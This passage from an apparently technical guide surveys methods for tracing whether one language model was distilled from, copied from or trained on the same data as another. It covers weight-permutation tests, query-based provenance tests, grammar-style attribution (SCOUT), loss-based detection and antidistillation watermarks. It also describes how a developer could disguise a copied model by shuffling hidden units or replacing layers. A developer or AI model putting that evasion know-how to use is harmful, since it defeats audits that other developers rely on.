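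Measurement error makes C look less important than it is. To correct for this, the investigator divides the predicted figure by C's reliability. With a reliability of 0.8, the predicted figure rises from 0.24 to 0.30, which is still well below 0.7.

If A was distilled from C and B was then distilled directly from A, B should correlate with C at 0.6 × 0.7, or 0.42, which is close to the 0.4 in this example. But the same correlations would appear if B and C had both been distilled from A, so the investigator would still need the release dates. The test also depends on choosing the right C. If A and B were both distilled from a model that nobody thought to measure, they would again seem to share something directly.

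### A lineage hypothesis that failed

Models can also share a feature that is unrelated to distillation, even when many of them are students. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) reports a clear example in 14 small models, though the feature is how they represent truth internally rather than a value. The paper uses pairs of sentences that differ by one word, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". Subtracting a model's internal activity for the false sentence from its activity for the true one, over many pairs, reveals a direction that separates truth from falsehood.

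Vicidomini found such a direction for each of 33 kinds of fact, including people's citizenship and native language, and measured the angles between the directions. The pattern of angles was similar in every pair of models, with an average correlation of 0.80 after correction for measurement error.

Before running the test, Vicidomini had recorded the hypothesis that shared distillation lineage explained this likeness. Meta had distilled the two Llama 3.2 models in the set from larger models, and Google had done the same with Gemma 2 2B. The test added two models trained without a teacher, OLMo-2-1B and TinyLlama. If distillation had caused the likeness, these two should have matched the other models less well. Instead, they matched them slightly better:

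| Model | Distilled from a larger model | Average correlation with the other models |
|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama | No | 0.82 |
| OLMo-2-1B | No | 0.80 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Yes | 0.79 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Yes | 0.78 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Yes | 0.76 |

An investigator looking only at the Llama and Gemma models might have attributed the close resemblance among the students to distillation. The comparison with models that had no teachers showed that the resemblance doesn't require distillation. Vicidomini openly reported that the hypothesis had failed, and this case is a good reason to record such hypotheses in advance.

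Vicidomini goes further and concludes that distillation had no measurable effect on this property, but the test is too indirect to establish that. Llama and Gemma had different teachers, so distillation gave no reason to expect them to be alike. A student should mainly resemble its own teacher, and neither the large Llama teacher nor the large Gemma teacher was among the 14 models. The models did correlate more strongly within families (0.86) than between them (0.79), which suggests that some kinds of common origin do affect this property.

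### The decisive experiment

The most direct way to separate distillation from shared data is to add more groups to the experiment with new students of A and of an unrelated assistant. The investigator would take several base models from different families and give each the same brief training in how to answer questions. The next step is to make copies of each one and train them on different data:

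- A's answers to a fixed set of prompts;
- answers to the same prompts from an unrelated assistant;
- answers to the same prompts written by people;
- a public preference dataset that A's developer is likely to have used.

The groups should have similar amounts of data and the same topics, or a difference between them might come from the subject matter. It would also help to train two more groups on the same pairs of answers, with A picking the better answer for one group and people picking it for the other. That would show how much of A's values can pass through its judgements alone. Every group needs many students with different random seeds, because a single student may match A by luck.

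The investigator would then calculate each student's excess similarity to A and compare it with B's. Suppose 24 of 40 students trained on A's answers are at least as similar to A as B is, but only 6 of 40 students trained on the preference dataset are. The likelihood ratio in favour of distillation over that dataset is 0.60/0.15, or 4. The estimate is rough because there are so few students. The true rate for the preference dataset could plausibly be from 7% to 29%, which would put the ratio between about 2 and 8.

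The main experiment by Tang and Yen comes close to the distillation half of this design. Their teachers were the original Qwen3-32B and the two opposed versions of it. They kept only science and mathematics questions that all three teachers could answer correctly, and trained three students from different families on the correct solutions. All the students therefore saw the same questions, and the training data contained no harmful requests or refusals.

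The opposing Qwen teachers avoided harm in 56.3% and 24.9% of scenarios, a difference of 31.4 percentage points. Their Qwen2.5 students differed by 27.7 points and their Granite students by 23.5. The students therefore kept far more of the teachers' difference than the 2% to 13% that Liu and colleagues found for political and religious opinions, so training on ordinary task answers can sometimes pass on much of a teacher's trait. The two teams used different traits, teachers and students, and nobody has shown which of these explains the different results. Step-by-step solutions may also carry more of a teacher's habits than short answers do.

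The transfer was also uneven. Opposing versions of a Mistral teacher had less effect on their students than the Qwen teachers did, and the Granite students among them hardly differed. Even the Qwen teachers' students showed no consistent difference in how often they complied with harmful requests, although that is also a safety behavior. A real student might therefore share only part of its teacher's fingerprint.

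Tang and Yen also traced some of the influence to about 2% of positions in the solutions, where the two teachers would have chosen different next words, often ordinary ones such as "how" or "rather". Leaving these positions out of training reduced the difference between the Granite students by 59% and between the Qwen2.5 students by 29%. Leaving out the same number of random positions did not reduce it substantially.

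Other studies include some of the remaining groups. Liu and colleagues trained models on human opinions and also distilled models from teachers, but the distillation experiments used smaller base models and different questions, so the results aren't directly comparable. Bhatia and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen models on shared datasets, including GPT-3.5's answers, but didn't measure whether the results resembled GPT-3.5 more than other assistants. Christian and colleagues controlled the base model and the preference data carefully, but studied reward models.

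None of these teams trained the same base models separately on a teacher's answers, a shared preference dataset and human answers, and then compared their whole value fingerprints. Until someone does, an investigator has no measured likelihood ratio for distillation against shared data, and has to rely on the reasoning in the table and on evidence other than values.

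## Ruling shared weights in or out

Two assistants may have similar values because one is a modified copy of the other, or because both are modified copies of a third model. An investigator should check this early, because a copied model starts with its parent's values without being trained on another model's outputs. Christian and colleagues found that a base model's leanings can persist even after training on tens of thousands of preferences. An investigator who has both models' weights can determine almost beyond doubt whether they share a origin of this kind. If only the models' answers are available, current tests can show that the two behave alike, but similar behavior can have other causes.

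### Comparing the weights

In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) developed a test of whether two models started training from separate random weights. The null hypothesis, the assumption being tested, is that the models did. Because the test concerns only where the weights came from, two models count as independent even if they were trained on the same data or one learned from the other's answers.

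The test works because the order of a model's hidden units is arbitrary. Hidden units are small calculations, each with its own weights, and each of the model's blocks has thousands of them. Swapping two units along with their connections changes the list of weights but not the model's output. The random weights at the start of training are equally likely to come in any order, and standard training methods treat all the units alike, so a copy of model A with its hidden units shuffled is as likely a result of A's training as A itself.

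Suppose the investigator makes 99 shuffled copies of A and measures how close each one's weights are to B's. If B started from separate weights, the real A is one of 100 equally likely candidates, and it has a 1 in 100 chance of being the closest. If B is a fine-tuned copy of A, its first unit still resembles A's first unit, its second resembles A's second, and so on, so the real A comes closer than any shuffled copy. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the null hypothesis is true. Ignoring ties, it is

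p = (1 + shuffled copies closer to B than A is) / (1 + all shuffled copies)

This p-value is exact and requires no reference pool. The assumption that every order is equally likely is correct for hidden units, though it is wrong for rankings of values.

With 99 copies, the p-value can't fall below 0.01. A faster version pairs the hidden units in A with those in B to give the highest total similarity, then measures how closely the pairing follows the original order. If the models are unrelated, the pairing is a random shuffle, and its correlation with the original order has a known distribution, which gives a p-value for each block. To combine L blocks, the investigator calculates −2(ln p₁ + … + ln p_L), which follows a chi-squared distribution with 2L degrees of freedom if the models are unrelated.

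Zhu and colleagues applied these tests to 21 models with the same architecture, which form 210 pairs. Public documentation showed that 69 of the pairs were related, and the tests found them all. These are some of the results for Meta's Llama 2 7B:

| Compared with Llama 2 7B | Built on Llama 2? | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 7B | No | 0.60 |
| Vicuna 1.1 | No | 0.16 |
| Vicuna 1.5 | Yes | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
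| Llemma | Yes | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |

Llemma, a mathematics model derived from Llama 2, had received 750 billion tokens of further training, 37.5% as much as Llama 2 itself, and the test still clearly showed its origin. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, derives from Llama 2 70B. Comparing next-word probabilities worked much less well. By that measure, CodeLlama, a programming model built on Llama 2, was further from Llama 2 than the original Llama was.

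Similar training did not cause extra false alarms. Researchers trained two OLMo models on the same dataset with different starting weights and a different data order, then ran four tests at each of four points in training. One of the 16 p-values was below 0.05, about as many as expected by chance. However, training stopped at 18 billion tokens, less than 1% of what Llama 2 received.

### Copies in disguise

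The exact test assumes nothing about how B's developer trained the model, so a dishonest developer can't make the test give a false match. But the developer can easily make it miss a real match by shuffling B's hidden units, which leaves B's output unchanged. The test also requires both models to have the same architecture.

For these cases, Zhu and colleagues designed a test that pairs the two models' hidden units by their activity. In many current models, each hidden unit calculates two values, called "gate" and "up", and multiplies them. A developer who reorders the gate values must apparently reorder the up values in the same way, or the output will change. The investigator runs the same text through both models and pairs their units twice, once by gate values and once by up values. The two pairings agree if one model is a shuffled copy of the other, but only by chance if the models are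 unrelated.

There is no proof that this test gives exact p-values, but it behaved as if it did. Its results were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1 for the 141 unrelated pairs and were close to zero for all the related pairs. The test also detected the link between Vicuna 1.5 and Llama 2 after an attempt to hide it by replacing layers of Vicuna with wider ones and training them from scratch, one layer at a time. It found the link even in the retrained layers. Replacing every layer at once might hide the link better, but the cost would be closer to that of training a new model.

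The method also works when a developer has reused only part of a model. Zhu and colleagues used it to identify the blocks of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta probably kept when it cut the model down to make Llama 3.2 3B. For architectures without gates, they trained a substitute layer to imitate the original and tested the substitute. This gave a value of about 3 × 10⁻⁶¹ for GPT-2 and a fine-tuned version of it.

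### What a weight test leaves open

A positive test for shared weights explains shared values without any distillation, but it doesn't rule distillation out. Llama 3.2 3B inherited weights from Llama 3.1 8B, and Meta also distilled it from larger models. A positive test also doesn't show which model came first. Two models that different teams built on Llama 2 will test as related even though neither team used the other's work.

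A negative result rules out shared weights but leaves four other possible explanations for a match, including distillation and shared data. Identifying a particular teacher requires evidence from the text the models write.

Access to the weights is often the main obstacle. If A's weights are secret and B's are public, only A's developer can compare the two directly, and outsiders have to trust the result or ask for an independent auditor. But anyone can compare B with other public models to find out which one it was built on. This helps even if the suspicion concerns A, because values that B shares with its own base model need no further explanation.

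### Testing with queries only

When the weights of either model are unavailable, the investigator can compare answers. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, send both models the same short, random prompts and record the next token each model considers most likely. They avoid prompts such as "To be or not to", which nearly every model would continue in the same way. The measure is simple:

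agreement of A and B = prompts with the same next token / all prompts

No fixed level of agreement proves descent, so B also answers alongside control models, which serve the same purpose as the reference pool in a comparison of values. A's agreement with B must be significantly higher than every control model's. Suppose that A and B agree on 45% of 1,000 prompts, and the closest control agrees with B on 40%. A standard test for comparing two proportions gives

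z = (0.45 − 0.40) / √((0.45 × 0.55 + 0.40 × 0.60) / 1,000) ≈ 2.26

which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.012. The researchers use the Holm–Bonferroni method to allow for the number of comparisons. With ten controls, the smallest of the ten p-values must be at most 0.005, the next at most 0.0056, and so on up to 0.05 for the largest. The closest control usually has the largest p-value, so A would pass here if it clearly beat the other nine. With only 300 prompts, the same percentages would give a p-value of about 0.11, and A would fail.

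Nikolić and colleagues tried this on over 600 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models. When the researchers didn't specify a suspected parent, the test found 80% to 90% of the derived models using 3,000 prompts per model, and 90% to 95% of the parents it identified were correct. When they did specify one, nearly all positive results were correct. These are good results for a test that needs only one token per prompt. But many of the models in the benchmarks were derived from others, and a larger share of positive results would be wrong in a group where few models were. The models tested were also small, with at most 4 billion parameters.

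On the larger benchmark, raising the number of prompts from 500 to 2,000 increased the share of derived models the test found from 56% to 77%, but lowered the share of correct verdicts from 95% to 92%. With enough prompts, even a slight similarity becomes statistically significant, and slight similarities often have causes other than descent. For instance, two medical models may agree unusually often because they were trained on similar text.

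The choice of controls matters even more. When the researchers used four random controls instead of all 57 on the larger benchmark, fewer than 10% of the positive verdicts were correct. If the controls are all general assistants, a programming model will seem related to any other programming model. Controls that descend from A without the tester's knowledge hide a real match, as they do in a reference pool.

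A positive result is also harder to interpret than one from a weight test. The benchmarks measured how well the method finds models that developers made by adapting another model, not how often it would flag a student that had learned from A's answers but had different weights. If distillation is a serious possibility, a positive result shows that B is unusually close to A but doesn't establish that it contains A's weights.

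### Family trees built from answers

Some researchers compare many models at once and arrange them in a family tree. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked 165 models for one-word answers to ten requests, such as naming a random number between 1 and 100, in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic. Most models got each request 30 times in each language. The survey cost $34.44. Language models are bad at choosing randomly, and each has its own biases. In English, Qwen3-Max chose 42 every time, Llama 3.3 favoured 53 and Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47.

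Bruckner measured the distance between two models' answers on a scale from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for no overlap. Two halves of the same model's answers were typically 0.140 apart, and two different models were 0.463 apart. For 59.5% of the models, the model with the closest answers belonged to the same documented family, compared with 18.4% expected by chance.

But when Bruckner cut the tree into 19 groups, one for each family label, the groups hardly matched the families. The adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and averages 0 for random groups, was only 0.023. Bruckner attributes this partly to 17 models from various companies that were all labelled "other". Bruckner's second explanation is that related models tend to be near each other without forming compact, separate groups. This seems more important, since the "other" models make up only a tenth of the sample.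 A model's nearest neighbour is therefore a useful lead, but the large branches of the tree mean little.

Even a model's nearest neighbour can be a misleading guide to its family. When the nearest neighbour was a Claude model, the model being classified was also a Claude model in only 54% of cases. For GLM, a Chinese family, the figure was 100%. An accuser who finds that B's closest match is Claude should know how often models from other families also match Claude most closely.

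An unusually small distance is more informative. Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, was 0.141 from an open Qwen model, about the typical distance between two samples from one model. That makes shared weights a strong possibility, but Bruckner rightly presents it as a statistical finding, not an accusation. The company that hosts a model can also affect its answers. In 10 of 34 comparisons, the same model served by two providers showed a larger distance than the closest 5% of pairs of different models, so the investigator should query each model through its developer's own service where possible. The survey excluded models that can't answer without reasoning first, so its error rates don't apply to them.

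Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLM DNA*, built a tree from longer answers. They gave 305 models 600 prompts and converted each answer into an embedding. They joined each model's 600 embeddings into one very long list of numbers, then multiplied it by a random matrix to get a much shorter list, the model's "DNA". By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, such a projection is very likely to approximately preserve the distances between the long lists. The length required for the shorter lists grows only with the logarithm of the number of models.

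The team then trained a classifier to distinguish 83 pairs of documented relatives from 83 random pairs. Its best average score (AUC) on pairs held out from training was 0.994, meaning a related pair would rank above a random pair about 99% of the time. An earlier method, PhyloLM, scored 0.788. But most random pairs are easy to reject because the models have little in common. Models that share data but not weights are the hard cases for an investigator, and the experiment did not test them separately.

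The mathematics guarantees only that models with similar answers get similar DNA, whatever made the answers similar. An earlier version of *LLM DNA* counts fine-tuning, distillation and reinforcement learning as "evolution". A branch on the tree can therefore represent weight lineage, data lineage or both. For example, Wu and colleagues see the development from Llama 2 to Llama 3 in their tree, but Zhu and colleagues' weight test found no sign that Meta reused weights between the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 (p = 0.57). The generations may resemble each other because Meta used similar data and methods.

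### Shared data and shared tokenizers

*TokenPrint* measured how much similarity comes from shared data alone. It gives models 250 unfinished sentences, such as "The capital of France is", and lists each model's 20 most probable next tokens. The score for a sentence is the number of tokens on both lists divided by the number of distinct tokens across the two lists. If two models share 10 of their 20 tokens, the score is 10/30, or 0.33.

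Some of this overlap has nothing to do with the question. A tokenizer is the component that splits text into tokens, and models with the same tokenizer can share common word fragments whatever the prompt. To estimate this, *TokenPrint* compares A's list for one sentence with B's list for a different sentence. It calls this score the null and subtracts it:

excess = score on the same sentences − score on mismatched sentences

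The null averaged 0.089 for pairs of models that share a tokenizer and 0.054 for other pairs. It varied even more between families, from 0.027 for pairs of Llama models to 0.128 for pairs of Qwen2.5 models. Without the correction, this difference alone would make two Qwen2.5 models seem about 0.10 more alike than two Llama models.

These were the average scores for different relationships among 32 models:

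| Relationship | Uncorrected score | Excess |
|---|---|---|
| Same training data, separate weights | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Fine-tuned model and its base | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Successive generations from one developer | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| No documented relationship | 0.22 | 0.17 |

Models that shared only their data were at least as similar as models that shared weights. The top two rows are averages of only three pairs each, but models from other organisations support the finding. Cerebras-GPT was trained on the same text as the Pythia models in the top row, but it has a different developer and tokenizer. Its excess similarity to Pythia, measured on the models' final output, was 0.35, compared with 0.15 for unrelated models. A high score on this kind of test therefore can't distinguish a copy from an independent model with the same pretraining data.

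The correction also leaves two problems. Unrelated models still have an average excess of 0.17 because they give many of the same answers to the same questions, so the investigator must compare a score with 0.17 rather than zero. Different tokenizers can also hide a match because they split the same word differently. Models with Pythia's training data and a similar tokenizer scored 0.43 against it, while Cerebras-GPT scored 0.35, probably because its tokenizer differs more. Nikolić and colleagues' test also compares single tokens, so it could have the same problems. A shared tokenizer is only a weak sign of shared weights, since a developer can train a new model with a published tokenizer.

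### After heavy retraining

Extensive further training can erase a model's resemblance to its parent long before it removes the traces in the weights. Nvidia's Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B-v1.5 is a documented descendant of Llama 3.3, but Bruckner found it closer to Qwen models than to any Llama model, so an investigator who relied on the family tree would have named the wrong base model. Bruckner concludes that heavy post-training overwrote the signs of its origin. Training data or feedback from Qwen could explain why it came to resemble Qwen models, particularly as Nvidia used a Qwen-based reward model for another Nemotron, but nobody has tested this.

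DeepSeek trained Qwen and Llama models on R1's answers, and the resulting models show the same effect to different degrees. In *TokenPrint*'s uncorrected scores, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen student still had an overlap of 0.57 with its base. The Llama student's overlap with its base was only 0.29, not much above its 0.23 with Ministral, an unrelated model. *TokenPrint* also ranked 33 candidates for each of five such students. The true base came first once and second to a close relative four times. Such a ranking is useful for choosing which weights to compare, and the weight test can then show which candidate is the base.

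The Llama student also gives slight evidence that distillation can make a model behave more like its teacher's family without shared weights. *TokenPrint* compared 13 models' most likely first tokens with those of DeepSeek-V3, a close relative of R1. The Llama student agreed with DeepSeek-V3 on 79% of prompts, while its Llama base agreed on 69%. The student started from that base's weights, so those weights can't explain the extra 10 points.

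But the increase doesn't identify DeepSeek as the teacher. Two Qwen3 models agreed with DeepSeek-V3 on 86% of prompts, more than any known student did, and InternLM, from another Chinese developer, matched the best students at 85%. As a group, the students did not agree with DeepSeek-V3 significantly more than the other models (p = 0.13). The study also did not include a copy of the same Llama base trained on another teacher's answers, which might have shown just as large an increase.

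The same comparison is useful for values. Suppose a weight test shows that B was built on an open model C. If B's excess similarity to A is 0.5 and C's is only 0.1, something in B's later training brought it closer to A. The investigator should then measure other assistants that unrelated developers built on C. If they average 0.45, ordinary post-training of C accounts for most of the change, and little of it is specific to B. If they stay near 0.1, B's later training data becomes the most likely explanation.

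## Testing whether a model learned from another's text

Even if a weight test shows that B isn't a copy of A, B may have learned from A's answers. An investigator can look for signs of this in B's writing. A model trained on another model's answers copies their sentence patterns, stock phrases and formatting, and these appear in its answers to almost any question, including those unrelated to values. A's developer can also hide a statistical mark in A's answers and later check whether B reproduces it.

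### Comparing grammar

*Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* introduced SCOUT, a method that compares the grammar of models' answers, in September 2026. The investigator asks B and a pool of candidate teachers the same questions, usually 200, and needs only the text of their answers.

A program labels every word with its part of speech, so "Let me start" becomes verb, pronoun, verb. It keeps the punctuation and formatting symbols. It counts how often each run of three, four or five labels appears in the first 2,000 characters of each answer. Replacing words with labels makes the counts depend less on the subject of the question, but the patterns can still be very distinctive. Llama 3.3 puts its working under numbered step headings, Qwen3-8B often writes "let me", and GPT-OSS leaves out subjects and articles, as in "Need third". An older Llama 3 model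 wrote "I hope it is correct" in 140 of its 200 answers to one set of mathematics questions.

Averaging a candidate's counts over all its answers gives its profile. Some patterns are about equally common in every candidate's answers, so they can't help to tell the candidates apart. For each pattern, SCOUT divides the standard deviation of its frequency across the candidates by its average frequency, and drops the 15% of patterns with the lowest results. The distance between B's answer to question i and A's profile is then

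d(i, B, A) = 1 − cos(counts in B's answer, A's profile)

The cosine is 1 if the answer and the profile contain the patterns in the same proportions, and 0 if they have no patterns in common.

These distances can mislead, because a candidate with a bland style may be close to everyone. SCOUT corrects for this by measuring how far the other candidates are from A. Let m(i, A) be the average distance between their answers to question i and A's profile, and let s(A) be the standard deviation of all these distances. The calibrated score is

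z(B, A) = average over all questions of [d(i, B, A) − m(i, A)] / s(A)

Suppose B's average distance is 0.40 from A and 0.38 from another candidate, C. Without calibration, C looks like the teacher. But suppose the other candidates are on average 0.50 from A, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and 0.40 from C, with a standard deviation of 0.04. B's score is then −2 for A and −0.5 for C. B is unusually close to A, but most of the other candidates are also close to C.

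SCOUT picks the candidate with the lowest score if the gap between that score and the next lowest is large enough. Otherwise it abstains, because the evidence doesn't single out a candidate. The researchers set the required gap using other students whose teachers they knew. The gap in the example is 1.5.

### Trials with known teachers

The researchers tested SCOUT on 19 small student models trained on mathematics answers and 19 trained on conversations. The teachers were GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-8B. The candidate pool also included Google's Gemma 3 27B, which had taught none of the students. A student counted as detected only if SCOUT identified its real teacher on two separate sets of questions. The researchers then repeated the test with the real teacher removed from the pool, so any candidate SCOUT accepted was a false alarm.

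The researchers compared SCOUT with two earlier methods. PoS Templates, which Wadhwa and colleagues published in 2025, also uses parts of speech, but trains a classifier to assign each answer to one of the candidates. It has no built-in way to abstain, so the researchers added one based on the gap between its two highest probabilities. DistillDetect, by Rawat and colleagues, measures the probability the student assigns to each candidate's text.

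| Method | Detected, mathematics | False alarms, mathematics | Detected, conversation | False alarms, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCOUT | 18 of 19 | 0 of 19 | 15 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| PoS Templates | 14 of 19 | 11 of 19 | 11 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| DistillDetect | 11 of 19 | 3 of 19 | 13 of 19 | 5 of 19 |

SCOUT did best on both counts. It raised no false alarms among 19 students, but its true false-alarm rate may be above zero. Even if the students were independent, a 15% rate would produce no false alarms about one time in 20. At that rate, a positive result on mathematics would multiply the odds that a student was distilled rather than of unrelated origin by about 6. The true multiplier may be much higher, but 19 students are too few to establish that.

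Released models are harder to test, because developers usually keep training a model after distillation. The researchers therefore turned to DeepSeek's two small Qwen students of R1 and the twelve later models built on them. Ten of the twelve had received reinforcement learning or similar training without any new text from R1, and the other two had seen more of it. For each set of questions, every method had to choose among ten candidates. This is how many of the twelve each method correctly assigned to R1:

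| Method | Two mathematics sets | Two conversation sets |
|---|---|---|
| SCOUT | 12 and 12 | 12 and 12 |
| PoS Templates | 9 and 9 | 1 and 1 |
| DistillDetect with the right checkpoint | 12 and 12 | 0 and 4 |
| DistillDetect with the wrong checkpoint | 3 and 3 | 2 and 2 |

SCOUT also identified R1 as the source for both of DeepSeek's distilled models, but not for either of the Qwen models DeepSeek had started from. With only five questions drawn at random from one of the conversation sets, it identified 11.7 of the twelve on average.

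SCOUT's perfect score on all four sets is impressive, but it is limited evidence of general accuracy because all twelve models come from the same two parent models and have the same teacher. SCOUT also had to name a model in this test, so the result doesn't show how often it would raise false alarms among models with a long training history.

The conversation results depend heavily on how many patterns SCOUT drops. On one of the two conversation sets, it identified all twelve models when it dropped 10% or 15% of the patterns, but only five when it dropped 5% and one when it dropped 25%. On mathematics, it identified all twelve at every setting. But in the earlier trials with mathematics students, dropping 25% produced false alarms for at least 13 of the 19. An investigator should choose what percentage to drop before looking at B, and trust a match on mathematics more than one found only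 in conversation.

The claim that a teacher's style survives later training has better support. The researchers followed 13 other public series of models, with five teachers between them, from before distillation to the final release. On mathematics questions, every model moved towards its teacher's grammar during distillation and was still closer to it at each later stage than it had been at the start. The same happened with Dream-7B, which generates text by gradually filling in a whole passage instead of writing word by word. Its training data included answers from both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and its grammar moved towards both.

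### Comparing a model with its earlier version

DistillDetect asks whether B's training made A's text more predictable to B. The investigator collects answers from each candidate and calculates B's loss on them, which is the average negative log probability that B assigns to each token. A lower loss means that B finds the text more predictable. The investigator does the same with a reference model, ideally the version of B from just before the suspected distillation. A's score is

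score of A = reference model's loss on A's answers − B's loss on A's answers

The subtraction matters because some text is easy for any model to predict. Suppose B's loss is 0.90 on A's answers and 0.70 on C's, while the reference model's losses are 1.20 and 0.80. Judged by B's loss alone, C seems the more likely teacher. Subtracting B's losses from the reference model's gives 0.30 for A and 0.10 for C, so B's training brought it much closer to A. In Rawat and colleagues' trials, the student's loss alone never identified the teacher when the teacher was Qwen3-8B or GPT-OSS, while the difference identified the right teacher for all 19 students. In one test, 32 of a teacher's answers were enough to identify it.

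Now suppose the investigator uses a checkpoint (a saved version of the model) from after B had learned from A. That checkpoint already predicts A's answers well. Its losses might be 0.91 on A's answers and 0.74 on C's, which gives scores of 0.01 for A and 0.04 for C. The effect of distillation cancels out, so the scores reflect only later training. This is why DistillDetect's correct verdicts on the mathematics questions fell from twelve to three when the researchers used DeepSeek's distilled models as the reference. An outsider could easily make this mistake, because a company may publish only the later checkpoint or not say what training came before it.

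The poor results on conversation are harder to explain, since DistillDetect detected 13 of the 19 students trained on conversations. The reference model may be the cause. DeepSeek started from base models specialised in mathematics, and almost any further training could have made ordinary conversation more predictable to them, whoever wrote it. Rawat and colleagues found a similar weakness when they tested a student built on a Llama assistant. The method identified GPT-OSS as the teacher when the reference was that assistant or an older one, but failed when the reference was either of the corresponding base models.

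DistillDetect also needs more access than SCOUT. The investigator needs the probabilities that B and the reference model assign to a given text, which usually means having their weights. The candidates' full written reasoning is also important. When Rawat and colleagues used only R1's final answers, the method failed to identify R1 as the teacher of any of seven known students. Many companies hide their models' reasoning or show only a summary, so the method may miss the teachers that people most want to test for.

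The threshold for accepting a match doesn't transfer well to new teachers. In Rawat and colleagues' own trials, DistillDetect detected 13 of 19 students and raised no false alarms when the threshold was set using students of the same three teachers. When they set it without any students of the teacher being tested, five of the 19 students produced false alarms once that teacher was removed from the pool. The method also detected all twelve students of the other two teachers but only one of the seven students of Llama 3.3, which doesn't write long reasoning.

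Rawat and colleagues then tried the method on three cases with no known answer. Between November 2024 and March 2025, Alibaba's QwQ-32B moved toward DeepSeek-R1 more than toward any other candidate. DeepSeek released R1 in January, between those dates, so it is plausible that Alibaba used R1's text. For R1, OpenAI's o1 and an early version of QwQ ranked near the top. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS, R1 and the early QwQ ranked highest, but this result is almost impossible to interpret because OpenAI has published no suitable earlier checkpoint and the team had to use GPT-2 XL, a far older model, as the reference. The researchers present all three results as preliminary.

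A further clue about R1 comes from o1 and o3's unusually frequent use of characters outside ASCII, the basic set of English letters, digits and symbols. Rawat and colleagues compared o1's original answers with versions in which codes replaced these characters. The replacement raised loss, measured against a reference model, by 0.057 to 0.073 for four students of o1, by at most 0.037 for nine models that probably hadn't learned from o1, and by 0.94 for R1. That fits with R1 having seen text from o1, but R1's reference was a much smaller and older DeepSeek model, so the size of its increase isn't comparable with the others. Rawat and colleagues rightly treat the test as a cue and not as sufficient evidence.

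### Expert-routing signatures

Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Leave It to the Experts*, looked for inherited habits in how a model routes tokens internally. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The team measured how often each expert handles a given subject and how often each pair of experts works on the same token. They then compared teacher and student using a distance that ignores the experts' arbitrary numbering.

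Many models have no experts, or their routing isn't public. To test a suspected teacher and student in these cases, the team trains a separate mixture-of-experts model to imitate each one's answers to 280 prompts, then compares the routing of the two imitations. They evaluated this method with DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher and nine pairs of students. Both students in a pair were trained on the same subject, such as chemistry or programming, but only one learned from R1.

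When the team used the students' real routing, the method picked the right student in eight of the nine pairs. The team reports this as 94% because it averages over four groups of subjects. When the team used imitations of both teacher and student, the method was right in all nine pairs. Guessing would get all nine right once in 512 attempts, so the signal is probably real.

It is less clear that the signal comes from routing. The imitations learn only from text, so they can't contain anything about B's internal workings beyond what its answers reveal. In effect, this version of the test is another way of summarising text. A classifier trained on the models' writing was right in seven of the nine pairs, and with so few pairs the difference is small. The method was also never tested on choosing between R1 and another teacher, or on abstaining. For now, expert routing seems less useful than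 SCOUT for accusing a particular company.

### Marks planted in advance

A developer who expects distillation can prepare for it with a watermark. In the most common type, a secret key and the last few tokens determine which half of the vocabulary is "green" at each point in the text, and the model slightly favours green tokens. Students inherit a weaker form of this preference, so the developer checks how often B chooses green tokens. If B has never seen marked text, the share should be close to one half. For n separate positions with an observed share g, the probability of so high a share by chance is at most

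p = exp(−2n(g − 0.5)²)

A share of 52% gives p = 0.45 with 1,000 positions, which is worthless as evidence, and p = 0.0003 with 10,000.

Favouring green tokens makes the teacher's answers worse, because the green half often leaves out the best next word. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, reduce this cost by concentrating on the words a student is most likely to learn. They use a small model, the proxy, to stand in for the unknown student. If the proxy gives token t a probability q(t), and all green tokens together a probability L, they adjust the teacher's preference for t in proportion to

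q(t) × (1 − L) if t is green, and −q(t) × L if it isn't

Suppose L is 0.5. A green word with a probability of 0.4 gets a boost of 0.2, but a green word with a probability of 0.001 gets only 0.0005. A standard watermark would favour both equally, so it would sometimes make the teacher choose a very odd word.

The team trained 100 students on mathematics answers carrying the new mark, 100 on answers with a standard watermark, and 100 on unmarked answers. They set the two marks so that the teacher solved about the same share of problems with each, 67% with the new mark and 66% with the standard one. In the most realistic version of the test, the students came from a different model family than the proxy, and the team could see only the students' output. The team detected 55% of the students trained on the new mark and 24% of those trained on the standard one, using thresholds that flagged none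 of the students trained on unmarked answers.

That is a clear improvement, but the mark still makes the teacher much less accurate. With a weaker version of the new mark, the teacher solved about 80% of the problems, so a company would have to give up about 13 points of accuracy to catch roughly half of the students. Few companies would give paying customers a model that much less accurate. Xu and colleagues suggest marking only the answers to suspicious users, but the student's data may then contain both marked and unmarked text, which weakens the signal.

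Other watermarks mostly avoid this problem. They leave the probability of each token unchanged on average over all possible keys, and use the key only to make the random choice between tokens. As a result, they leave fainter evidence in a student's text. Earlier detectors counted favoured tokens, which works only where the student repeats short sequences from the marked text.

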